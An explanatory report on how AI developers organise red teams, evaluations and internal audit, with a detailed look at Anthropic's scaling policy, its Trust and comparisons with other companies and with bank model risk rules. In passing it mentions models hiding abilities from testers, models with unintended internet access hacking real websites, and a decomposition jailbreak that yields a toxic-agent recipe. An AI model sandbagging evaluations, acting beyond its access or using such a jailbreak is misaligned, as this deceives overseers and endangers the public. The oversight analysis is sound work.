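# Independent red teams and audit functions inside AI companies, and how their budgets and mandates are justified

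## Red teams, internal audit and what makes them independent

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ people to find fault with the company's own work. Some of these employees attack a model before release to see what harm they can make it do. Others measure its dangerous abilities, or check whether colleagues follow the company's published safety rules. The company they criticise pays all of them. Researchers disagree about where such staff should sit in the organisation, who should fund them and whether employees can do the job at all, partly because different writers use words like "red team" and "audit" to mean different things.

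### Four kinds of checking

A red team is a group of people who attack or probe a model, product or safeguard to find failures before others do. NIST, the US standards agency, defines the practice in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" and adds that testers often work with the developers. The team produces a list of failures, recording for each one the request, the version tested and the answer it gave. A short list may mean that the model is safe or that the attackers lacked imagination, and the list alone doesn't show which. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns regulators against treating red teaming as a synonym for AI testing, because it is only one phase of testing. Red teaming once meant questioning a whole plan from its conception,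 including the incentives behind it, but *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that AI companies have narrowed it to a search for flaws in finished models.

In a model evaluation, evaluators give a model a fixed set of tasks and report a score, such as the share of harmful requests it refuses. Because the tasks stay the same, they can compare this month's model with last month's, which a list of failures does not allow. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) points out that the people who develop a model often evaluate it themselves during training, and that their wish to ship quickly may lead them, knowingly or not, to play down a worrying score. Before release, a separate team may run further evaluations with prompts the developers have never seen.

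Schuett distinguishes two meanings of "internal audit". In the loose sense, it is any audit that a company's own employees carry out. In corporate governance, it is a company function that checks whether risk management works and reports to the board of directors, not to the managers it checks. Auditors in this strict sense give an opinion on controls. They might report, for instance, that company rules require a biology evaluation before every release and that staff skipped it twice last year. They can report this without getting a model to produce a bad answer. The profession calls such a statement assurance. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) defines assurance as evidence-backed statements that governance, risk management and controls are effective.

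An outside evaluator is an organisation, not owned by the developer, that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety practices and produces a report, which may be made public. Gomez and colleagues name METR, which looks for dangerous capabilities; Apollo Research, which studies scheming and deception; and Irregular, which assesses a model's skill at cyberattack. They found little evidence that outside assurance covers a company's governance or its compliance with its own safety framework, the published policy on how it will handle severe risks.

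### Two traditions

Red teaming comes from the military. Majumdar and colleagues trace the colour to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government with red as the Soviet Union, and the US military was using "red team" as a formal term by the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). In the 1980s the National Security Agency brought the practice to computer security, where independent evaluators posed as attackers against classified systems. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended red teaming for AI and listed as an open question how to get people to act on the lessons of an exercise. Companies now also use red teaming in publicity. They often advertise that red-teamers tested a new product, which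 eases the fears of the public, governments and investors, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024).

Internal audit grew out of bookkeeping. Its professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), began in New York in 1941 with 24 members and had more than 210,000 eighty years later, according to *The Institute of Internal Auditors Celebrates Its 80th Anniversary* (2021). Brink, one of the founders, recalled in *Internal Auditing* (1978) that early internal audit departments checked compliance with accounting procedures and looked for fraud. They typically reported to a lower-ranking finance executive, more often than not the officer responsible for the accounts they examined. Reporting lines to the board came later and were more common in banking and insurance, where staff handled cash and securities. In 1978 Brink still thought the relationship with the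 board was often poorly defined, and he held that an employee is unavoidably less independent than an outside auditor.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), an early proposal for auditing algorithms from within, combined the two traditions. Its authors, most of them at Google, wanted a dedicated team of employees to audit an AI system before launch in five stages: defining the scope, mapping the people involved, collecting documents, testing, and reflecting on whether to go ahead. The testing stage included attacking the system. They chose employees because insiders could examine training data and intermediate models, while outsiders could usually query only the finished product, after it had begun to affect people. They acknowledged that internal auditors share an interest with the team they audit. The proposal is an audit in Schuett's loose sense, since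 auditors present findings to leadership and product teams but do not have to answer to the board.

### The three lines model

The three lines model is the usual way to decide who checks whom. Line managers are responsible for risks, risk specialists support and challenge those managers, and internal audit checks both groups. Banking supervisors began to recommend an earlier version after the 2007–2008 financial crisis, and the IIA (2020) published the current one.

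The board decides how much risk the company will accept and delegates the running of the business to management. The managers closest to each risk are responsible for it. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, takes these managers to be the research and product leads, with a senior executive such as the chief technology officer at the top. In practice this group is the development team, which trains a model and prepares it for release. The risk, legal and compliance teams provide the developers with expertise and also monitor and challenge their work. Internal audit is separate from both groups and reports to the board on how well they perform. For example, when a chief risk officer tells directors how large the risks are, the chief auditor tells them how far to trust that assessment.

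*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) maps the lines onto an AI provider in the same way, with a developing department, a risk management department and an audit department. AI companies also have teams that fit less neatly. Technical safety, ethics and policy staff could do the work of risk specialists, but Schuett thought that they rarely saw risk management as their responsibility, and that companies should arguably avoid assigning it to them. A red team could sit almost anywhere, because the name describes its work and not whom it reports to. Developers can attack their own system, risk specialists can advise them on how to do it well, and internal audit can hire a red team to check whether the other two groups missed something.

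The IIA treats the lines as roles and lets one team both own a risk and challenge how it is managed. The only strict boundary it draws is around management. Risk specialists fall inside that boundary because they contribute to management's decisions, and they are "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines". A safety team that helps decide whether to release a model therefore counts as part of management, even if its head speaks to the board every month.

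In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, 75 per cent of those who knew the model said that their organisation followed it. Popularity is weak evidence that the model works, and Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics from banking also worry that risk specialists may see only what line managers choose to show them, a concern that carries over easily to AI.

### Six parts of independence

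In 2003 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the US military's red teams and judged their record "mixed at best". Its report, *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), explains why the panel thought some had worked. The IIA, the professional body for internal auditors, set out what its members need in *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024). The two documents list much the same requirements, and together they suggest six parts of independence that a company can grant or withhold separately.

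Independence depends partly on the reporting line, the chain of managers above a team who set its budget, pay and promotions. Under the standards, the chief auditor answers to the board, which authorises the appointment and any removal. Management still has some influence, since the chief auditor usually also reports to the chief executive for administrative purposes, and the board only gives senior management "input" on the chief auditor's pay.

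Independence also depends on who controls the budget. The IIA wants the board to approve the audit budget, and considers independence damaged if cuts prevent auditors from doing their job. A budget is protected if the managers whose work is being tested cannot cut it. The Defense Science Board found similar protection in a Navy programme that had looked for weaknesses in American missile submarines since the early 1970s, and listed stable funding among the reasons the programme had lasted.

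The team also needs some choice over what to test. Auditors propose a plan and the board approves it; a manager who then tries to narrow the scope is interfering. Independence also depends on access and on the right to be heard or to publish. The standards call for unrestricted access to data, records and staff, and for auditors to meet the board at least once a year without executives present. Publishing is a different matter, and the Defense Science Board named leaks to outsiders as a typical cause of red team failure because they make decision-makers lose confidence in the team.

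Finally, internal auditors are deliberately not given the power to stop a release. The IIA protects their independence by keeping them out of management's decisions. An auditor who could block a launch would share responsibility for the release decision, and could hardly give the board an impartial opinion on it afterwards. The Navy programme handled this by making its red team directly accountable to a senior official outside the submarine programme who could order changes.

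A team's mandate, the written authority that says what it may examine, whom it tells and what it can stop, may cover some of these parts and omit others. The Defense Science Board came across several lopsided cases:

- In one missile-defence programme, small groups of young engineers got a problem, a workshop and no classified information about the system they were trying to defeat. The lack of access was deliberate, since they stood in for an unsophisticated enemy. They built countermeasures, some of which flew in tests, but the panel could not tell whether anyone running missile defence had taken much notice.
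- In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large war game, the organisers promised the commander of the enemy side some freedom of action and then orchestrated events so that he had none. He had a part in the exercise and no real choice of what to test.
- Theodore Postol, a professor at MIT, analysed photographs and other evidence of Patriot missile intercepts in the 1991 Gulf War. He answered to nobody in the programme and could publish, but he worked without an insider's access.

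According to the panel, a red team can be too independent. It ends up as "just another sideline critic" if it keeps too far away from the programme it challenges, though it risks capture if it works too closely with it.

### One finding in two companies

In a hypothetical case, a tester finds a week before launch that a new model will give a workable recipe for a toxic agent if the user splits the request into five innocent-looking questions. She can reproduce this nine times out of ten.

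At one company the red teamer reports to the head of product, and she tells him about the recipe that afternoon. He controls the engineers who can build a filter, and he can move the launch date. If he takes her seriously, the problem may be fixed in two days without a committee meeting. But he also promised the date, and he decides her bonus. He might ask whether a chemist would find the recipe useful, have her repeat the test on the final version, and list the problem as something to watch after launch. A careful manager could do all of this in good faith. His office writes the summary for the board, which records that red teaming is complete. She had good access and the attention of the one person able to stop the launch, but once he has said no, she has nobody else to tell.

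At the other company, she reports to a committee of the board, which approved her budget in January. The head of product can neither close her finding nor reword it. She calls the committee's chair, a part-time director who knows more about finance than chemistry. The committee doesn't meet for another three weeks, so the chair calls the chief executive. The chief executive asks the head of product, who says the existing filter will be enough. A director now has to choose between two confident experts before Friday. If the committee has the power to hold a release, it can hold this one while somebody repeats the test. Otherwise the directors can only press the chief executive, and the launch may go ahead even though everyone knows about the fault. Either way, the repair falls to the same engineers, who barely know the tester and have just heard about the fault from their superiors.

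Small changes to the mandate would change both outcomes. A written rule that any finding this serious goes to the board in the tester's own words would ensure the first tester was heard without changing her place in the company. If the second tester had received the model only on the last day, with a limit on the number of queries, she might never have tried the five questions.

There are three main views on how AI companies should organize red teams and audit functions. One is that the checking function should report to the board and be separate from the managers it checks. Another is that testers belong within the development and safety teams, where they know the model and can get problems fixed. The third is that only outsiders are independent enough, and that they should work inside the company as embedded evaluators with nearly the same access as employees.

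## How the leading developers arrange internal testing and review

At Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, employees test models and senior managers decide whether to release them. The companies differ in who reads the test results before that decision and in what the board learns. Anthropic has published its procedure in enough detail to trace a finding from the tester to the board.

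### Anthropic's testers

Anthropic's testers are spread across the company. The best documented group is the Frontier Red Team, which is part of the Policy organisation, according to the job advertisement *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*. Its engineers build autonomous AI systems that imitate an adversary, stage contests between attacking and defending agents, and connect Anthropic's model Claude to robots and other hardware. Being in Policy presumably keeps the team out of the chain of managers who train models. It also gives the team a second audience, outside the company. The team's public page, *Frontier Red Team*, says its mission is to speed up coordination on AI safety by producing evidence of new risks for decision-makers in national security, policy and industry. The advertisement says recruits' work will inform decisions at the highest levels of the company, but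 it names no person or committee who has to read that work.

According to Anthropic's *Alignment*, the company's Alignment team develops methods and data for training Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also tests whether the finished models stay that way. The people who know most about how a model might misbehave can therefore examine it early. However, they are also examining their own work, which the Institute of Internal Auditors allows for risk specialists but not for auditors.

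Anthropic also attacks its own safeguards, such as the classifiers that screen conversations for help with biological weapons. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways past these filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays members of the public for successful attacks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as met on 6 October, almost three months early. Staff had built an automated attacker and compared its findings with those of bounties that ran from April to September. The bounty participants were outsiders with a strong incentive to find flaws, but Anthropic chose the goal and planned to judge success through its own report.

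Some of the evidence in internal reviews comes from surveying staff. By February 2026 Claude was passing most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show how close it was to automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic based its judgement mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members. Few people are better placed to know what a model can do for an AI researcher, but all 16 worked for the company whose plans depended on the answer. That would still have been true if the red team had been moved to another department.

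### From a finding to a release decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary safety framework. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* explains that the company keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 and other legal requirements.

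Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out what its models can do, what protections are in place and why the company thinks the remaining risk is justified. Each report goes through four steps:

1. Internal experts assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Colleagues look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
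3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report together with the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to do about development and deployment.
4. After approving the report, they send it, their decision and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the directors.

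If the tester who found the toxic-agent recipe worked at Anthropic, she could object at the second step to a draft that played down her finding. Her objection would accompany the report, and the directors would see it even if the chief executive had dismissed it, but they would see it only after the decision.

They might see it much later, because Risk Reports do not accompany each release. When Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. The four steps apply to the periodic reports. For releases between those reports, the policy provides only that the Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments.

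In one case, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report before Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model. Their approval is required if the argument that competitors' models already expose the world to much the same danger, which the company calls marginal risk analysis, plays a major role in the decision. An outside check is most needed here because almost any company in a race could use this argument. However, the policy does not name anyone to judge whether the argument's role was "major", and the executives who write the justification are the ones who would rather not wait for the board.

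Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployments, reviews large contracts, proposes changes to the policy, interprets it where the wording is unclear, ensures that the work has enough resources, and receives reports of violations. In a bank, a risk manager would do some of this and an auditor would check the result. At Anthropic one person does most of it, and the policy doesn't specify who appoints the officer, who sets the officer's pay, or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. After Anthropic revised the policy in 2024, the technology site AI Productivity reported that the post had gone to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. Schuett's mapping of the three lines model places a senior research executive among the managers who own the risk.

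Anthropic's testers also have weaker commitments to invoke than they once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing if it reached the next level of dangerous capability without adequate protections. A tester who showed that a model had reached that level without them had in effect shown that the company must stop. Version 3.0, from February 2026, treats the strictest protections as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. The company still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. In other circumstances, the same finding is now one consideration in an argument that two executives judge.

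### What the Trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the closest thing Anthropic has to an independent overseer. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes five trustees who would at first choose one of the company's five directors and later three, and who would get advance notice of certain important board actions. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. The filing also states that trustees own no shares and are independent of management and investors.

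Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, gave the Trust a part in reviewing risk, in addition to its role in choosing directors. Anthropic (2026) lists three changes: the Trust can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, it approves the company's choice of reviewer, and the company has to brief it regularly. The power to ask for a review matters because outside review is otherwise compulsory only when the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher could not tell whether to agree with it.

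Reviewers need experience with evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and their revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The organisation, the people doing the review and any managers above them must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people must also have no close personal ties to anyone at the company. Anthropic's own testers would not qualify, because they draw a salary from the company. Many presumably own equity in it too, since the Frontier Red Team advertisement offers to match donations of equity.

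A reviewer sees everything in the report except what the law obliges Anthropic to withhold, and may publish criticism of the report or of how the company handled the review, as long as it reveals no confidential information. But the reviewer mostly reads what Anthropic has written. The company expects to spend "some time" on follow-up questions, which is far less than an embedded evaluator would want. The review may also arrive five weeks after the executives have decided, because Anthropic sends out the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The company hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust see a report, and may eventually require this.

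The Trust had not used its new power by the next Risk Report, in August 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews AI companies' safety documents at length, noticed this and wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that, as a trustee, he would request a review next time at the latest. A few months without a request proves little, and the trustees may have been satisfied with what they read. But the power offers protection only if the trustees use it, and they need to know enough about AI to recognize when a report deserves a second opinion.

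The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may not have the expertise to judge a safety report. The company's registration statement describes the Trust as a body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Its newest members in 2026 were Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) says the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If that is right, trustees who receive a worrying report are little better placed to judge it than a part-time director of a chemical company who knows more about finance than chemistry. They can ask for their own expert, but would first have to suspect that they need one.

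The Trust's independence is also limited. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on the board, and the president, Daniela Amodei, chairs it. When the company goes public, they and the five other co-founders will hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, so the trustees' power to replace most of the board would depend on those two groups not uniting against them.

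### Complaints, compliance and disclosure

Anthropic employees who think the company has broken its policy can report it, anonymously if they prefer, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company updates the board quarterly on all reports, including unfounded ones, and promptly tells it about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic also promises to protect employees who make reports from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement clauses to keep current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. In March 2026 it published an expanded version of the procedure that lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation.

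This channel is well suited to reporting breaches of the rules. It is much less useful to a tester who thinks the chief executive has misjudged a risk, because the policy gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the right to make that judgement. If they followed the four steps and got the answer wrong, nobody has broken the policy. The tester can raise her objection in the internal feedback, but she has to trust that a director reads it.

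The policy provides for two regular checks on compliance. The first is an internal review of how the company is carrying out the policy, though the policy does not specify who conducts it. The second is a third-party review, roughly once a year, which focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The third-party reviewer could therefore check whether executives had received the internal criticism before they approved a report, but not whether they were right to ignore it.

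In its first internal review, published in October 2024, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had replaced some of the test tasks named in its policy. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step, and the tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and made the testing rules more flexible. One of its reasons was that the three-month schedule had pushed staff to test often rather than well. The company that missed the deadline also judged the lapse harmless and changed the deadline. Each of these decisions may have been correct, but an outsider could not tell. An auditor who answers to the board is supposed to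 take over judging whether such lapses are harmless.

Anthropic discloses a lot. Mowshowitz was sceptical of its Risk Reports at first but changed his mind because the August edition contained alarming information that the company could have withheld, including that it had run unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. He also recalls an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access and hacked real websites in three incidents. By his account, Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review, so the episode is evidence of poor monitoring as well as candour.

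At least 200 Anthropic employees see the unredacted version of each risk report. Until July 2026, the policy promised that version to all staff with regular clearance, who now get one with minimal redactions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of the risk from Claude and related models. According to Mowshowitz, Claude raised a concern he shares, that staff who know which measurements will count may end up trying to influence the results. The concern is sensible, but Claude is not an independent reviewer, since Anthropic trained it.

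### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's policy, assigns a Safety Advisory Group to review the evidence on a model and recommend what protections it needs. The chief executive, or somebody he designates, can accept or reject the recommendation. Leads for particular risks report to the head of safety. The company's 2026 reorganisation of its Preparedness team is in dispute.

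OpenAI's board has more power over a release than Anthropic's, at least on paper. When OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint every director, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto safety decisions, according to Fortune (2026). This lets the committee stop a launch without first replacing anyone. But nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board, and Fortune adds that the chief executive, Sam Altman, selected the current board himself. The committee may therefore be too close to management to use its veto. Fried, who wrote a paper on such corporate guardians, has almost the opposite worry. He told Fortune that the present directors are no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and he returned within days.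 Directors who answer to nobody may use a veto in ways that do damage.

In its 2025 reports on the Gemini models, Google DeepMind distinguished between evaluations that the development team runs while it trains a model and "assurance" evaluations run by a group outside that team. Developers learn the broad results of the assurance evaluations but do not get the prompts, so they cannot train the model to pass. "Assurance" has a looser meaning here than it does among auditors, since the group tests only the model. A Responsibility and Safety Council of senior staff reviews models before release.

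Microsoft has had a central AI Red Team since 2018. It attacks products from across the company, which gives the testers some independence from any one product manager. Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, executive officers or their delegates receive the test results for the most capable models, along with a recommendation, and decide whether to deploy them. Meta's framework from the same month leaves the decision to a leadership team, which can approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards.

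| Company | Who tests | Who reviews the results | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (policy of July 2026) | Frontier Red Team, Alignment team and staff who attack the safeguards | Colleagues; outside reviewers in some cases | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI (framework of April 2025) | Safety teams and invited outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate, subject to a veto by a board committee |
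| Google DeepMind (Gemini reports of 2025) | Development team, then a separate assurance group | Responsibility and Safety Council | Senior managers, after the council's review |
| Microsoft (framework of February 2025) | Product groups and the central AI Red Team | Staff who prepare a recommendation | Executive officers or their delegates |
| Meta (framework of February 2025) | Research and product teams | A group from several disciplines | A leadership team |

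According to Mowshowitz, Elon Musk said in 2026 that xAI had no safety department because everyone at the company was responsible for safety. Mowshowitz calls this "rather bonkers crazy", though he agrees that the people who make models more capable should see safety as part of their job. If that is accurate, xAI has managers who own the risk, in the terms of the three lines model, but nobody whose job is to challenge them.

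### How independent the testers are

Anthropic's written rules give testers good access and several ways to be heard, but they are much weaker on who controls the testers' careers and money.

| Part of independence | What Anthropic's policy provides | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | No testing team answers to the board or the Trust | Weak |
| Budget | The Responsible Scaling Officer oversees resources; no money is out of management's reach | Weak |
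| Choice of what to test | A minimum list of threats; company experts choose the tests; the Trust can have a report reviewed | Partial |
| Access | At least 200 employees see unredacted reports; outside reviewers see nearly everything in them | Strong |
| Right to be heard or to publish | Internal criticism reaches the board and the Trust; outside reviewers can publish | Strong, but late |
| Power to stop a release | Two executives hold it; the board and the Trust share it when the case rests on competitors' risks | Weak for testers |

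The first two rows are more serious than the low score for stopping power, since internal auditors lack that power by design. The policy's only safeguard against an executive shrinking a team whose findings he dislikes is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is supposed to ensure that resources are sufficient but is also an employee.

The other companies have different strengths. OpenAI's is that a board committee can veto a release, although the Safety Advisory Group, which examines the evidence, can only make recommendations. Google DeepMind's assurance group has some control over what it tests because it keeps its prompts from the developers, and it has some distance from them while remaining part of management. Microsoft's AI Red Team is separate from the product groups but still part of the business. None of the three documents prevents management from controlling the testers' budget.

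Microsoft is also the only developer here whose framework explicitly includes internal audit. Its Frontier Governance Framework is subject to the company's ordinary corporate governance, including independent internal audit and board oversight. Microsoft had auditors long before it had frontier models, so it could extend an existing function, while a younger company would have to build one. Microsoft makes this commitment in a single sentence, without specifying how often the auditors review the framework or whether any of them can judge the quality of a biology evaluation. Anthropic's 21-page policy does not mention an internal audit function.

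## The case for a separate function that reports to the board

A board of directors learns about a new model mostly from the people who want to release it. Outside directors work part-time and cannot run the tests themselves, so they depend on what executives choose to tell them. Schuett warns that executives may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the managers who act for it know much more about the risk.

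A board can be misled even when everyone reporting to it tells the truth. Suppose the tester who found the toxic-agent recipe reports that she can get the model to produce it nine times out of ten. Her team leader shortens this to "some failures in long conversations", and the head of product files it under "known issues, being monitored". Both descriptions are true and save a busy reader time, but both managers also had a reason to cut the detail that might delay the launch.

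The temptation is greater when a company has promised to hold back any model whose safeguards are inadequate, because judging them inadequate is then extremely expensive for the people who have to decide. Schuett points out that these people might comply with the safety framework only superficially.

### What a separate reporting line changes

Suppose the company has a chief auditor, who finds the tester's original report while checking how staff handle serious findings. She sends her account of it directly to the board, so the head of product can't reword it. If he disputes her account, the IIA's professional standards require her to give the directors the facts of the disagreement so that they can decide whether to step in. She would normally talk to him first to make sure she presents his side accurately.

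An executive can't dismiss the chief auditor, because her removal needs the board's authorisation. He also can't simply delay handing over test records, because the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) counts slow answers to an auditor's requests as interference. It counts pressure to change a finding as a threat to independence. The chief auditor must tell the board at least once a year whether anything has compromised her independence, and she meets directors without executives present, ideally every quarter.

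The pay of the function's head is a weak point, since management sets it and only has to ask for the board's opinion. A company that fully accepted the argument for separation would have a board committee set her salary and bonus, and would tie neither to a launch.

The standards also let the chief auditor, the board and senior management agree that one of the usual conditions is unnecessary, provided the chief auditor records the reasons and what will compensate for its absence. A young company could use this exception sensibly, but it could also use it to remove much of the function's independence while still calling it internal audit.

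An auditor's separation from management also depends on who sits on the board. Anthropic's chief executive and president are both directors, so an auditor who reported to the full board would report partly to the managers she audits. To avoid this, she would need to report to a committee of directors who do not run the company.

### Schuett's argument

Schuett first made the case in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), which was about companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of intellectual work. His 2024 revision covers every developer of the most capable models. Both papers use "internal audit" in the strict sense, as the third of the three lines.

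The main benefit Schuett claims is that auditors would find risk management that doesn't work. For example, developers may never have tested for a particular dangerous ability, so auditors could examine how they choose their tests and ask what other companies run. Laboratory results may also not carry over to ordinary use. Auditors could check this by predicting later results from early ones, which would show executives how far they can rely on a test. Models might also learn to hide an ability from testers, and auditors with enough technical skill could look for this directly. Schuett suggests following the example of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, whose job is to demonstrate how the company's alignment methods could fail.

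Auditors could also hire an outside red team to attack the company's security. To learn whether staff follow the safety framework in substance, they could sit in on meetings, interview people and read the documents.

Schuett also thinks an audit function would keep the board better informed. His example is OpenAI in November 2023, when directors dismissed Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information and lied to them. Several of those directors then lost their seats. Many of the facts are not public, and Schuett doesn't claim that an audit function would have changed the outcome. But the case shows how much can go wrong when directors don't trust what they are told and have no source of their own. An auditor's report might have vindicated Altman or given the directors evidence they could show to staff and investors.

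The last benefit is that employees have a safe place to take complaints. Suppose an engineer thinks a model is showing early signs of seeking power, and her manager threatens to fire her for saying so. She could go to the auditors, who don't work for her manager. Because they are inside the company, she can speak freely without leaking anything dangerous. Schuett admits that this is not a typical job for internal audit.

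Schuett concedes three limits, one of which is that audit adds friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of the methods, which could have delayed the release by more weeks or months. He replies that rushing is expensive too, and points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The comparison is weak, because an auditor who reviews risk controls would have had no particular reason to catch a factual error in a demo. A better reply is that most audits don't have to delay a launch. Auditors can study past releases while the next one goes ahead, and their findings can improve later ones.

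Senior managers can also capture the auditors informally, whatever the formal reporting lines. Schuett therefore recommends outside auditors and independent red teams as a complement. But the problem is more serious than he acknowledges, as his own conditions for a successful audit show. The six conditions, taken from research on IT audits, include enough time, support from senior management, and quick and honest answers from the staff under review. The board can insist on enough time, but it can do little to make a busy research team be frank with an auditor.

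Finally, the benefits depend on finding the right people, and few candidates know both AI and auditing. A company can teach auditors about AI or teach AI governance specialists to audit, and Schuett would do some of each.

In 2024 he wrote that none of the leading developers seemed to have an internal audit function. That is no longer true of OpenAI. By July 2026 the company was recruiting for a team that would build internal audit "from the ground up", according to its job advertisement *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader*. The team describes itself as an independent assurance provider, and the new leader will support reporting to the board, executives and regulators. The job covers model governance, security and human oversight of AI. The advertisement doesn't mention tests for dangerous abilities or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so the team may audit areas such as cloud security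 without reviewing decisions to release models.

OpenAI lists the post under Finance. If the chief auditor works within that department from day to day, the IIA would see a conflict whenever her team audited finance, but not when it audited a safety team elsewhere in the company. The job requires at least 12 years' experience in a field such as cybersecurity or technology audit, while knowledge of AI risks is one item on a long list. OpenAI seems to be hiring auditors and expecting them to learn about AI. It also offers them equity, which gives them the same interest in a successful launch as everyone else at the company.

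### Effective challenge in banks

Banks offer the nearest working precedent. They use mathematical models to estimate, for example, how many mortgages will default next year, and a bank that trusts a bad model can lose a lot of money. The guiding principle of the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011) was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed.

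The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) says that challenge to a bank's models depends on incentives, competence and influence (the OCC supervises national banks). People have better incentives to criticise a model when they are separate from its developers and when the bank's pay and culture support criticism. They also need the technical skill to analyse the model, and enough authority, standing and backing from senior managers for others to act on their findings.

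A developer builds the mortgage model and tests it. Validators, who generally have no stake in whether the model passes, check the reasoning and data behind it, monitor how the bank uses it, and compare its forecasts with what borrowers did. The bank reviews each model at least once a year. Internal audit then judges whether this system works. An AI company that followed the same pattern would need both validators and auditors. Google DeepMind's assurance group, which keeps its test prompts from the developers, resembles the validators.

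The regulators also explained why a bank shouldn't rely on criticism from the managers who use a model. Managers concentrate on whatever affects their own results and are less likely to question an answer that helps them. A head of product at an AI company would presumably do the same, looking for mistakes in a test that threatens his launch but probably not in one that the model passed.

The bank rules support only part of the case for a separate function. A bank can separate validators from developers without having them report to the board. The 2011 letter also accepted that developers and users may do some validation work best, provided an independent person reviews it critically.

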